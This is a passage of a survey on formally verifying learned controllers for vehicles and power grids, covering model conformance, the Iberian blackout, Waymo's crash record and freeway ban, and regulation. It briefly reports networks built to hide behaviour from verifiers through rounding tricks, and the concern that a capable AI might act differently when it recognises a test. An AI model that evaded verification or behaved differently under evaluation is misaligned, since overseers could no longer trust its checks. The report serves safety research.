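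Combining the statistics with a proof still requires data. If a controller is provably safe for all errors up to some limit, someone must still show that errors exceed the limit in at most one run in a million, and conformal prediction needs at least 999,999 recorded runs for that. A controller that tolerated errors of 5 m instead of 1.2 m would surely fail less often, but without a million runs, an engineer can say how much less often only by assuming how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

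## Whether the assumptions of a proof hold in the real system

A proof about equations applies to a real machine only to the extent that the machine behaves as the equations describe. The verified racing car hit a wall in all ten runs because its model left out one effect, reflections. Even with an accurate model, a proof can fail to ensure safety if it ignores rounding in the computer's arithmetic or proves the wrong property.

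### Adding uncertainty to a plant model

Engineers usually fit a model by minimizing its average error, but a safety proof needs a limit on the largest error. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) keeps the fitted model and adds unknown terms to it, just large enough to account for every recording of the real system.

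The basic requirement is reachset conformance, which *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) defines through test cases. In each case, the model starts from the same state as the real system and receives the same commands. At every moment, the system's measured output must lie inside the model's reachable set, which contains all the outputs possible in the model at that moment. If this were true of everything the system could ever do, a safety proof for the model would also hold for the real system.

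Suppose test drives with the cruise control show that the car's acceleration differs from the model's by up to 0.3 m/s². The engineer adds an unknown term between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s² to the model's acceleration. If the controller doesn't correct for the error, after 5 s the follower may be 1.5 m/s faster and 3.75 m further forward than the original model predicts. The required gap includes 1.4 times the follower's speed, so it may also be 2.1 m longer, and a proof with less than 5.85 m to spare would fail.

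Lützow and colleagues tested their method on recordings of an industrial robot arm with six joints. They fitted the uncertainty to 200 recorded windows of about half a second each. The resulting model then covered about 98% of windows it hadn't been fitted to. If the model has d adjustable amounts of uncertainty and n recordings, the theory guarantees an average coverage of at least

1 − d/(n + 1)

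With d = 7 and n = 200, the guarantee is about 97%. Giving every variable its own uncertainty would have raised d to at least 24 and lowered the guarantee to 88%. Guaranteeing at most one miss in a million with d = 7 would require 7 million windows. The recorded signals were smoothed first, so the result doesn't cover any vibrations that the smoothing removed.

Reachset conformance checks each moment separately. That is enough to support a claim that voltage never exceeds a limit, but not a claim that it never stays above the limit for longer than 0.2 s, which matters for a relay that waits before it trips. The second claim needs trace conformance, where the model must be able to reproduce each recording as a whole. On a simulated pendulum, the model fitted for reachset conformance covered 99% of new recordings moment by moment but could reproduce none of them as a whole. The model fitted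 for trace conformance reproduced 98%, and its reachable sets were hardly larger, so there seems to be little reason to use the weaker requirement.

Full conformance means that a model covers the real system's behavior from every starting state and under every sequence of commands, and Lützow and colleagues state that finite data can't certify it. Like conformal limits, their coverage figures hold only if future cases resemble the recordings. A car modeled as braking at 8 m/s² might manage only 2 m/s² on ice, an error of 6 m/s², which is 20 times the limit from the dry-road example. An engineer who knows about ice can include it in the model, but the controller must then allow all year for a stopping distance of up to 100 m from 20 m/s, instead of 25 m, unless it can detect ice.

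Models of systems that switch between modes also need to include uncertainty about when the switch happens. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, modeled two robots that touch objects, and added uncertainty to both the motion and the change between free movement and contact. Grid models need similar uncertainty, because much of a grid's equipment changes mode when the voltage or frequency crosses a threshold.

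### What grid models miss about inverters

Solar farms, batteries and many wind farms connect to the grid through inverters. An inverter's response to a disturbance, such as a voltage dip, depends on its manufacturer's software, so it can't be calculated from physical properties the way a rotor's inertia can be calculated from its mass and shape. Manufacturers regard this software as a trade secret. According to *Plug-and-Play Stability Certificates Compliant with Black-Box Models of Devices* (2026), they tend to give grid operators only compiled programs, which operators can run in a simulation but not read. *Systematic Gray-Box Identification Methodology for Voltage Source Converters* (2026) describes detailed models as unavailable in all practical industrial cases.

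A compiled program is enough to simulate one disturbance at a time, but reachability tools and Lyapunov proofs need equations. *Plug-and-Play Stability Certificates* describes a method that partly avoids this need. An engineer applies small signals to the inverter at many frequencies and uses the measured response to certify that the inverter will be stable on the grid. The certificate applies to small disturbances under the operating conditions of the measurement. It doesn't cover an inverter that reaches its current limit or switches to another mode during a fault.

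Even the settings that owners are supposed to know are often wrong in the models. NERC (2025), which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, compared the settings owners reported for 150 inverter-based plants with those in the owners' model files and in the models of the whole grid. The table shows how often they matched.

| Setting | Field and owner's model file | Field and grid-wide model |
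|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 87% | 87% |
| Strength of response to high frequency | 40% | 30% |
| Strength of response to low frequency | 41% | 46% |
| Voltage at which low-voltage mode begins | 38% | 27% |
| Voltage at which high-voltage mode begins | 52% | 37% |

Some mismatches may be errors in the reported field settings, because many owners had to get them from manufacturers or consultants. That would still be a concern for anyone who wants to build a model. For the low-voltage setting, the values owners entered by hand matched their model files in 93% of cases, so comparing one model with another would have missed most of the problem.

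The voltage thresholds matter most for proofs about hybrid systems. Odunlami and colleagues argue that smooth equations are not enough on their own for grids dominated by converters. But a hybrid model with the wrong threshold switches an inverter's mode at the wrong moment. A proof could instead treat each threshold as unknown within a range. If each of 150 plants may or may not have switched, there are 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, possible combinations of modes. A verification tool would have to enclose these in far fewer, and therefore larger, sets.

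These errors have had consequences. Since 2016, NERC has analyzed ten large disturbances in which inverter-based plants unexpectedly cut their output, by nearly 15,000 MW in total. NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025) reports that planning studies hadn't predicted these events and that NERC's own simulations couldn't reproduce them. It also warns that a firmware update can reset control settings to their factory values. In the earlier example of a 60 Hz grid that loses 2% of its generation, a battery with a gain of 1.4 limits the frequency drop to 0.5 Hz. If an update halves the gain, the frequency drops by 0.71 Hz, even though the proof for the old gain is still correct.

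The official inquiry into the blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 found that a converter had behaved in a way that a standard grid model would leave out. Half an hour before the collapse, the grid oscillated at 0.63 Hz for several minutes. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator and therefore an interested party, attributed this to a possible internal fault in a power plant. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) summarizes the inquiry's final report, which also attributes the oscillation to a converter.

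This was a forced oscillation, meaning that a persistent disturbance was driving the grid. Lyapunov proofs that the grid settles usually assume there is no such disturbance. If a converter drives the grid at one of its natural frequencies, the response is about 1/(2ζ) times the response to a slow disturbance of the same strength, where ζ is the damping ratio. This factor is 50 for a damping ratio of 1% and about 8 for 6%. A proof could include the faulty converter in its disturbance set, but without access to the converter's software, the only safe assumption may be that its output can swing by its entire rated power.

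### From real numbers to a computer's arithmetic

Most proofs about neural networks treat the weights and signals as real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. In single precision, which uses 32 bits per number, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Adding 2²⁴, 1, 1 and −2²⁴ in that order therefore gives 0. Adding the two ones first gives the correct answer, 2. The order of addition often depends on the graphics processor and software library, and it can vary from one run to the next.

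Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point errors can invalidate published verification methods. They found inputs to a trained network that contradicted the robustness results of a supposedly exact verifier. They also constructed networks for which a second, approximate verifier gave wrong results.

Their attacks exploited careless arithmetic, which a verifier can avoid by rounding its bounds outward, as reachability tools do. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that this isn't enough. Outward rounding guarantees that the bounds contain the exact real-number result, but the deployed network may compute a different result. In the example, a verifier that adds the ones first makes no rounding errors and gets lower and upper bounds of exactly 2, while a computer that adds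 in the other order gets 0.

To test verifiers, Szász and colleagues built networks whose behavior depends on the numerical precision or the order of addition. One network recognized 98% of handwritten digits correctly in one precision and 0.1% in the other. They tried eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, which is part of the α,β-CROWN tool. Each missed the hidden behavior in at least two of the four kinds of network.

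These networks were sabotaged on purpose, so the results aren't evidence that ordinary controllers often fail this way. In single precision, rounding changes a sum of 20 terms by at most about a millionth of their total size. This is much smaller than an acceleration error of 0.3 m/s², and a small margin in the proof can cover it. The problem is more serious when a company buys a network from a supplier it doesn't fully trust.

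Szász and colleagues describe what a practically sound verifier would need, though they don't offer one. If the deployed computer always uses the same precision and order of operations, and the verifier follows both exactly, outward rounding is sound for the deployed network too. Fixed-point arithmetic, in which numbers have a fixed number of decimal or binary places, is another option because its rounding errors have known limits. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same gap by certifying networks as they run in floating point.

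Checkable proof certificates, a long-term goal at VNN-COMP, protect against bugs in the verifier. If the proof is about real numbers, even a perfect certificate doesn't rule out problems caused by rounding in the car. Timing needs the same care as arithmetic, since stepwise and continuous control led to opposite results in the pendulum benchmark.

AI is greatly reducing the human effort needed for formal software verification. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which the AI model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. By comparison, people needed 20 person-years to verify the seL4 operating system kernel. If this continues, proving that a controller's code correctly implements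 its mathematical description could become routine.

The plant model doesn't get easier to check in the same way. A proof checker can work from the complete text of a program, but it can't confirm that the M in a swing equation is the inertia of today's grid, or that a technician entered the right voltage threshold. AI can help fit models and look for missing effects, but somebody still has to measure the machine. Software proofs could help indirectly with inverters. A manufacturer could prove that its secret code always keeps the inverter's response within published limits, and grid operators could then use those limits in their models without seeing the code.

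### A grid that met its requirements and still collapsed

A proof can be correct about the real system and still rule out the wrong failure. The 2025 Spanish blackout illustrates this, although nobody had formally verified the grid. The operators' actions that morning achieved the kind of property that researchers prove about learned controllers, but the blackout still happened.

After the 0.63 Hz oscillation, a second one began at 0.2 Hz. Operators responded to both by reducing exports to France and connecting 11 more transmission lines. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) reports that damping rose from near zero to about 6% for the first oscillation and 4% for the second. At 6%, each swing is about 30% smaller than the one before, so the oscillations died out. A learned controller with a stability proof could have taken the same actions.

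The same measures raised the voltage. A lightly loaded high-voltage line produces reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering energy and pushes the voltage up. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) notes that the voltage was still within its operational range after these measures. In Spain, that range could extend to 435 kV on the 400 kV network. But Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* points out that generators could already disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, so the permitted range left almost no margin.

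The first large disconnection happened near Granada at 12:32:57, when the voltage on the 400 kV network there was only 417.9 kV. That is 4.5% above nominal, which is within even the stricter 5% limit in the safety filter of Albustami and colleagues. But relays don't always measure the voltage on the transmission network. Albustami and Taha explain that some plants disconnected because of high voltage on their own side of a transformer.

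The Granada plants had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. Within 24 seconds, the remaining alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too, and the Iberian grid collapsed.

Some of the requirements on individual plants had similar gaps. Many renewable plants kept their reactive power at a fixed proportion of their active power, typically about 0.2, whatever the voltage. When large plants of this kind reduced their output by about 500 MW in the last minute, they absorbed about 100 megavars less reactive power, just when the grid needed them to absorb more. Conventional generators had to meet a reactive power target at least 75% of the time, so they could miss it for six hours a day and still comply. No requirement covered how they responded to sudden changes.

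Better requirements might not have prevented the blackout, because some plants also violated the existing ones. ENTSO-E did not identify a single root cause, but it found that many protection settings diverged from the rules or didn't suit the grid's needs, and that some conventional generators missed their reactive power targets.

Albustami and Taha have since proposed a more useful definition of safety, based on the voltage each relay measures and how long the relay waits before tripping. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-bus grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, their method flagged every event that led to further disconnections within the relays' time window, and it never declared a plant safe that then disconnected within that window. When it lacks data about a relay, it reports that the result is inconclusive. But they proposed the definition after the blackout, which was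 the first in Europe to result from a cascade of excessive voltage.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove the safety of much more general AI systems in a similar way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI satisfies the specification in that world model. In the cruise control problem, the world model consists of the two cars' equations and the lead car's braking, and the specification is the minimum gap.

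The strongest reason to want formal proofs is that testing can miss rare failures, and a capable AI might behave differently when it recognizes a test. A verified safety filter also removes the need to understand the AI it supervises.

Critics doubt that anyone can write down the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols and can at best give guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world over short periods. The most worrying risks from AI involve human bodies and whole societies, which are too complex to model this way. Even with perfect rules, someone would have to measure the starting conditions in enough detail. The specification is also a problem, because nobody has a mathematical definition of harm.

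Advocates can reply that a world model only has to include everything that could happen, not predict what will. They can also avoid defining harm in general by proving narrower claims, such as that a DNA synthesis machine never produces a sequence on a list of dangerous ones. Critics can answer that a model that broad may leave the AI with no permitted action, and that a narrow claim leaves other routes to harm open, such as dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

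Some of the best evidence for formal verification comes from autonomous vehicles. The Munich researchers assumed only that pedestrians and drivers would stay within physical limits and traffic rules, without predicting what each one would do, and that was enough to keep their car out of collisions in its test drives. AI has also made proofs much less work to write, at least for software. The work required used to be a good reason to doubt formal verification.

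Grids provide better evidence for the critics. The basic physics of a grid is well understood, operators measure it constantly, and a voltage limit can be written in one line. Yet NERC couldn't reproduce major disturbances even in hindsight, and the Iberian grid began to collapse at a voltage that a reasonable specification would have allowed. A general AI system would usually operate in environments that people understand far less well.

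Still, many of the gaps in grid models exist because owners didn't keep records or manufacturers didn't share them. Regulators could change both practices without new mathematics, so the gaps don't show that good models are impossible.

The harder problem is finding reliable limits on how the surroundings will respond. Tires can't grip beyond a certain force, and an inverter can't deliver much more than its rated power, so a proof can rely on these limits without a detailed prediction of the response. It is hard to think of a comparable limit on what millions of people might do after reading an AI's advice. Proofs therefore seem promising for AI systems that act through a few physical controls, such as a brake or a generator's settings, and much less so for those that act mainly by influencing people.

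## Evidence from deployed vehicles and grids, and what regulators require

Driverless cars carry paying passengers, although no published proof appears to cover the networks that drive them. Developers rely on crash records, simulation and safety layers, and regulators mostly judge the same kinds of evidence. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the most detailed public record.

### Waymo's crash record

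By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly all of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
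| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These rates amount to about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and 3 serious crashes instead of 58.

The human crash rates come from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Crashes are more common in dense areas, so Waymo weights the human rate in each part of a city by the miles its own cars drove there. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles.

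The most debatable step is an adjustment for unreported crashes. Americans don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. If it does this by dividing by 0.68, the unadjusted human rate is about 2.6, and the reduction is 74% instead of 82%. The airbag comparison has no such adjustment and also shows an 82% reduction, so the result doesn't depend much on this step.

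The size of the reduction varies between cities mainly because human drivers' injury rates vary. Waymo's injury rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five cities, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles.

The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, and neither dataset includes much driving in snow. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles in which its cars still had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent human-driven models.

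Three serious crashes is a small number, but the gap is too large to be luck. If the true expected number were 9, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be about 2%, and 9 would still be 84% below the human figure. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough. Instead, it has simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

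The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently reached a similar result. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers reviewed the crash reports that self-driving car companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicates and events that weren't really crashes, they judged that a typical driver would have reported 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these police-reportable crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

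The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars did 4% worse than human drivers, though over few miles. These figures include crashes without injuries and come from an earlier period, so they don't contradict Waymo's own figures. A more serious limitation is that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates per mile.

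### Crash rates and proofs answer different questions

A crash rate measures the performance of the whole system on real roads, including cameras, maps, remote staff and the behavior of other drivers. A proof relies on assumptions about most of these. If reflections confuse a sensor often enough to cause crashes, as they did with the verified racing car, the crash rate will rise even if nobody anticipated the problem.

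Crash rates also include harm that a guarantee may exclude by definition. Of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, a category with a reduction of only 48%, compared with 96% for crashes at intersections. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into the back of them only 40% less often. Under the Munich group's definition of legal safety, a crash caused by an inattentive driver behind the car is not a failure of the car. Passengers can still be hurt in such a crash, and Waymo's statistics count those injuries regardless of fault.

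But a crash rate is an average over the past. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because separating them would leave too few crashes in each group. If a new release doubled the injury crash rate during its first 5 million miles, it would add about three crashes and raise the overall rate from 0.67 to 0.69, a change too small to notice. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that the software and vehicles keep changing, so old miles may not describe the current car. A verified safety filter would protect passengers against a bad release from its first mile, as long as the filter's assumptions held.

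Nor does a good average rule out a repeated failure in one particular situation.

### The freeway suspension

Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. The following spring, its cars started driving into construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, lists one such event in Phoenix on April 11 and five more on April 19, when cars drove past signs closing a ramp. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

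The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. New software was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. Every driverless car had the update by June 29. According to the recall report, the return to freeways began on June 25, while Sataua describes passenger rides returning gradually from late July.

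On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from driverless operation on the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a spokesperson's statement calling the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety." Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, but its cars still drive on city streets.

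Waymo says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions and, if so, they don't appear in its injury statistics. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, so the 82% reduction is weak evidence about safety on the roads the suspension concerns. The DMV acted on near misses, which is sensible when the people at risk are road workers on foot next to fast traffic.

The recall report gives two causes for the May events. In some cases, the software may have given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Formal methods could help much more with this cause than with the other, which was a failure to recognize the construction zone. If the software had recognized the closure, a safety filter could have treated the closed lane as outside the safe set and rejected any plan that entered it. When the software failed to recognize the zone, a filter relying on the same perception would have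 accepted the plan because it would also have treated the lane as open.

The specification would also need to be broader than those in most vehicle proofs. A car alone in a closed lane can keep a safe distance from every other vehicle, and so may a car that overtakes a police car during a traffic break. Both maneuvers could therefore satisfy Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which is mainly about such distances. Traffic rules cover these maneuvers, but someone has to turn "obey the officer" into a condition that a computer can check.

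### Safety layers in commercial cars

Several companies put a separate check around a learned driving system, but their public descriptions of it are much less specific than the theorems behind the academic filters.

In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a generative model proposes trajectories and an onboard validation layer "verifies" them, though not by mathematical proof. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as AI-based. The layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques such as reinforcement learning, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a plan breaks a limit or risks a collision.

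This differs from the Munich design, in which the checker is simple enough to prove things about. A learned checker can probably judge many situations that nobody has written rules for, but it can also make mistakes. It may not be fully independent either, because in the 2025 description the model that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If that model misses a row of cones, the check could miss them too. Waymo calls the layer independent, but its published descriptions don't give enough detail to determine how often the model and the check would fail together.

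Waymo justifies such a layer by arguing that large models remain unreliable in rare cases. "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate," its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

NVIDIA supplies a driver-assistance system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA in which an end-to-end network does the main driving and a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel. NVIDIA says the safety stack provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. Of the commercial designs described here, this is the closest to a learned controller with a conventional supervisor. A conventional program is easier to analyze than a network, but NVIDIA does not claim in its announcements to have proved the safety stack correct, and describes only guardrails and redundancy. One certificate it mentions is for ISO 21434,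 a cybersecurity standard that does not cover how the car drives.

Mobileye makes the most mathematical claim, describing Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as "open, comprehensive, and verifiable". The distance formulas are public and precise enough to check, but a proof about them would not show that the car measures distances correctly or that its software implements the rules. According to Mobileye's *AV Safety*, the German testing company TÜV SÜD certified Mobileye's safety approach in May 2026 for cars that drive themselves without supervision under set conditions. Such a certificate is useful as an expert judgment about an approach, but it does not formally prove anything about a controller.

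### Learned control in a grid control room

The best-known trial of a learned controller in grid operation took place in Jiangsu province, China. The local subsidiary of State Grid, the national grid company, installed a reinforcement learning program in a control center. Every five minutes, the program received a snapshot of the grid and chose settings intended to keep voltages within limits and reduce power lost in the lines.

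That task is much easier to supervise than the frequency control studied in most stability proofs. Rotor swings die out within seconds or minutes on a healthy grid, so a program that acts every five minutes mostly deals with a series of steady states. Before anyone applies a proposed setting, ordinary software can calculate the resulting voltages and line flows, and an operator can reject the setting if any of them violates a limit. This check doesn't require knowing the neural network's weights, and grid operators already trust the calculation.

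Like the VNN-COMP benchmark on generator schedules, it covers the new operating point but not the path to it. It also depends on the limits being right, and Spain's permitted voltage range was not right on the day of the Iberian blackout. A program that runs every five minutes is far too slow to respond to a collapse like that one. Protective relays have to act on their own in such an emergency, whether a person or a neural network chose the settings.

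A learned controller inside an inverter or a battery would be a harder case, because it acts many times a second, too fast for an operator to review its commands. A fixed limit on its output or a verified filter would have to block unsafe commands instead.

### What the rules for vehicles ask for

Under American federal law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and don't need approval before selling them. The government steps in afterward. Companies that operate automated vehicles have to report crashes to NHTSA, and a safety defect leads to a recall, as happened with Waymo's handling of construction zones. California also requires permits, so the DMV could act within a week. To get its freeway permission back, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. None of these rules requires a formal proof, and a proof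 about control alone couldn't meet the DMV's demand, which is largely about perception.

Europe and many other countries approve vehicles before sale, partly under rules that they negotiate at the United Nations. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways. It contains a requirement that looks much like a line from a safety proof. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the car has to avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is greater than

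v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in m/s. Other conditions apply too, such as the other vehicle's sideways movement having been visible for at least 0.72 s. At a difference of 10 m/s, the formula gives 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. This is the distance needed to remove that difference by braking at 6 m/s² (8.3 m), plus 0.35 s of delay (3.5 m), so it has the same structure as the stopping distances in the KeYmaera X and Munich proofs.

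A manufacturer could therefore try to prove that a model of its car meets the requirement. The regulation doesn't require such a proof. Authorities run physical tests and audit the manufacturer's safety documentation. A proof could be part of that documentation, but it wouldn't replace the tests.

Technical standards give more detail on what a manufacturer should consider. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. It recommends, but does not require, formal verification for ordinary software at its two highest levels of risk. ISO 21448 covers cars that behave wrongly even though nothing has broken, for instance when the software doesn't recognize a construction zone. Engineers following it look for the conditions, both known and unknown, that trigger such behavior and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 extends this work to components that use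 AI, including their training data. Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 requires formal proof for compliance.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is organized around a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. It leaves the choice of evidence largely to the developer, so formal proof is acceptable but optional. Waymo also uses a safety case to decide whether each release has an "absence of unreasonable risk". Safety cases suit formal verification well because they have to list the assumptions behind each piece of evidence. For example, a proof that the car keeps its distance would support one branch of the argument, but the proof assumes that the car detects every vehicle ahead, which would need separate evidence.

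### What the rules for grids ask for

Grid rules mostly specify how equipment must behave, whatever kind of controller it has. NERC's standard PRC-029, for example, requires inverter-based plants to stay connected and keep operating through voltage and frequency disturbances of specified size and duration. A learned controller would have to meet the same requirement, but the standard doesn't require formal proof. Its limits are a good starting point for a formal specification because they already define the disturbances and how long they last. NERC's finding that many plants' settings don't match their models suggests that checking installed equipment is more urgent than formal proof.

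The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic or the supply of electricity, among other kinds of infrastructure. Providers must manage risks, document these systems, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Providers of grid systems can usually assess their own compliance. The Act doesn't mention formal proof, though a proof could support a claim of robustness. Cars mostly fall under separate vehicle approval laws. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for infrastructure by up to 16 months, to December 2, 2027.

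People can oversee a controller inside an inverter only by setting its limits in advance and deciding when to switch it off.
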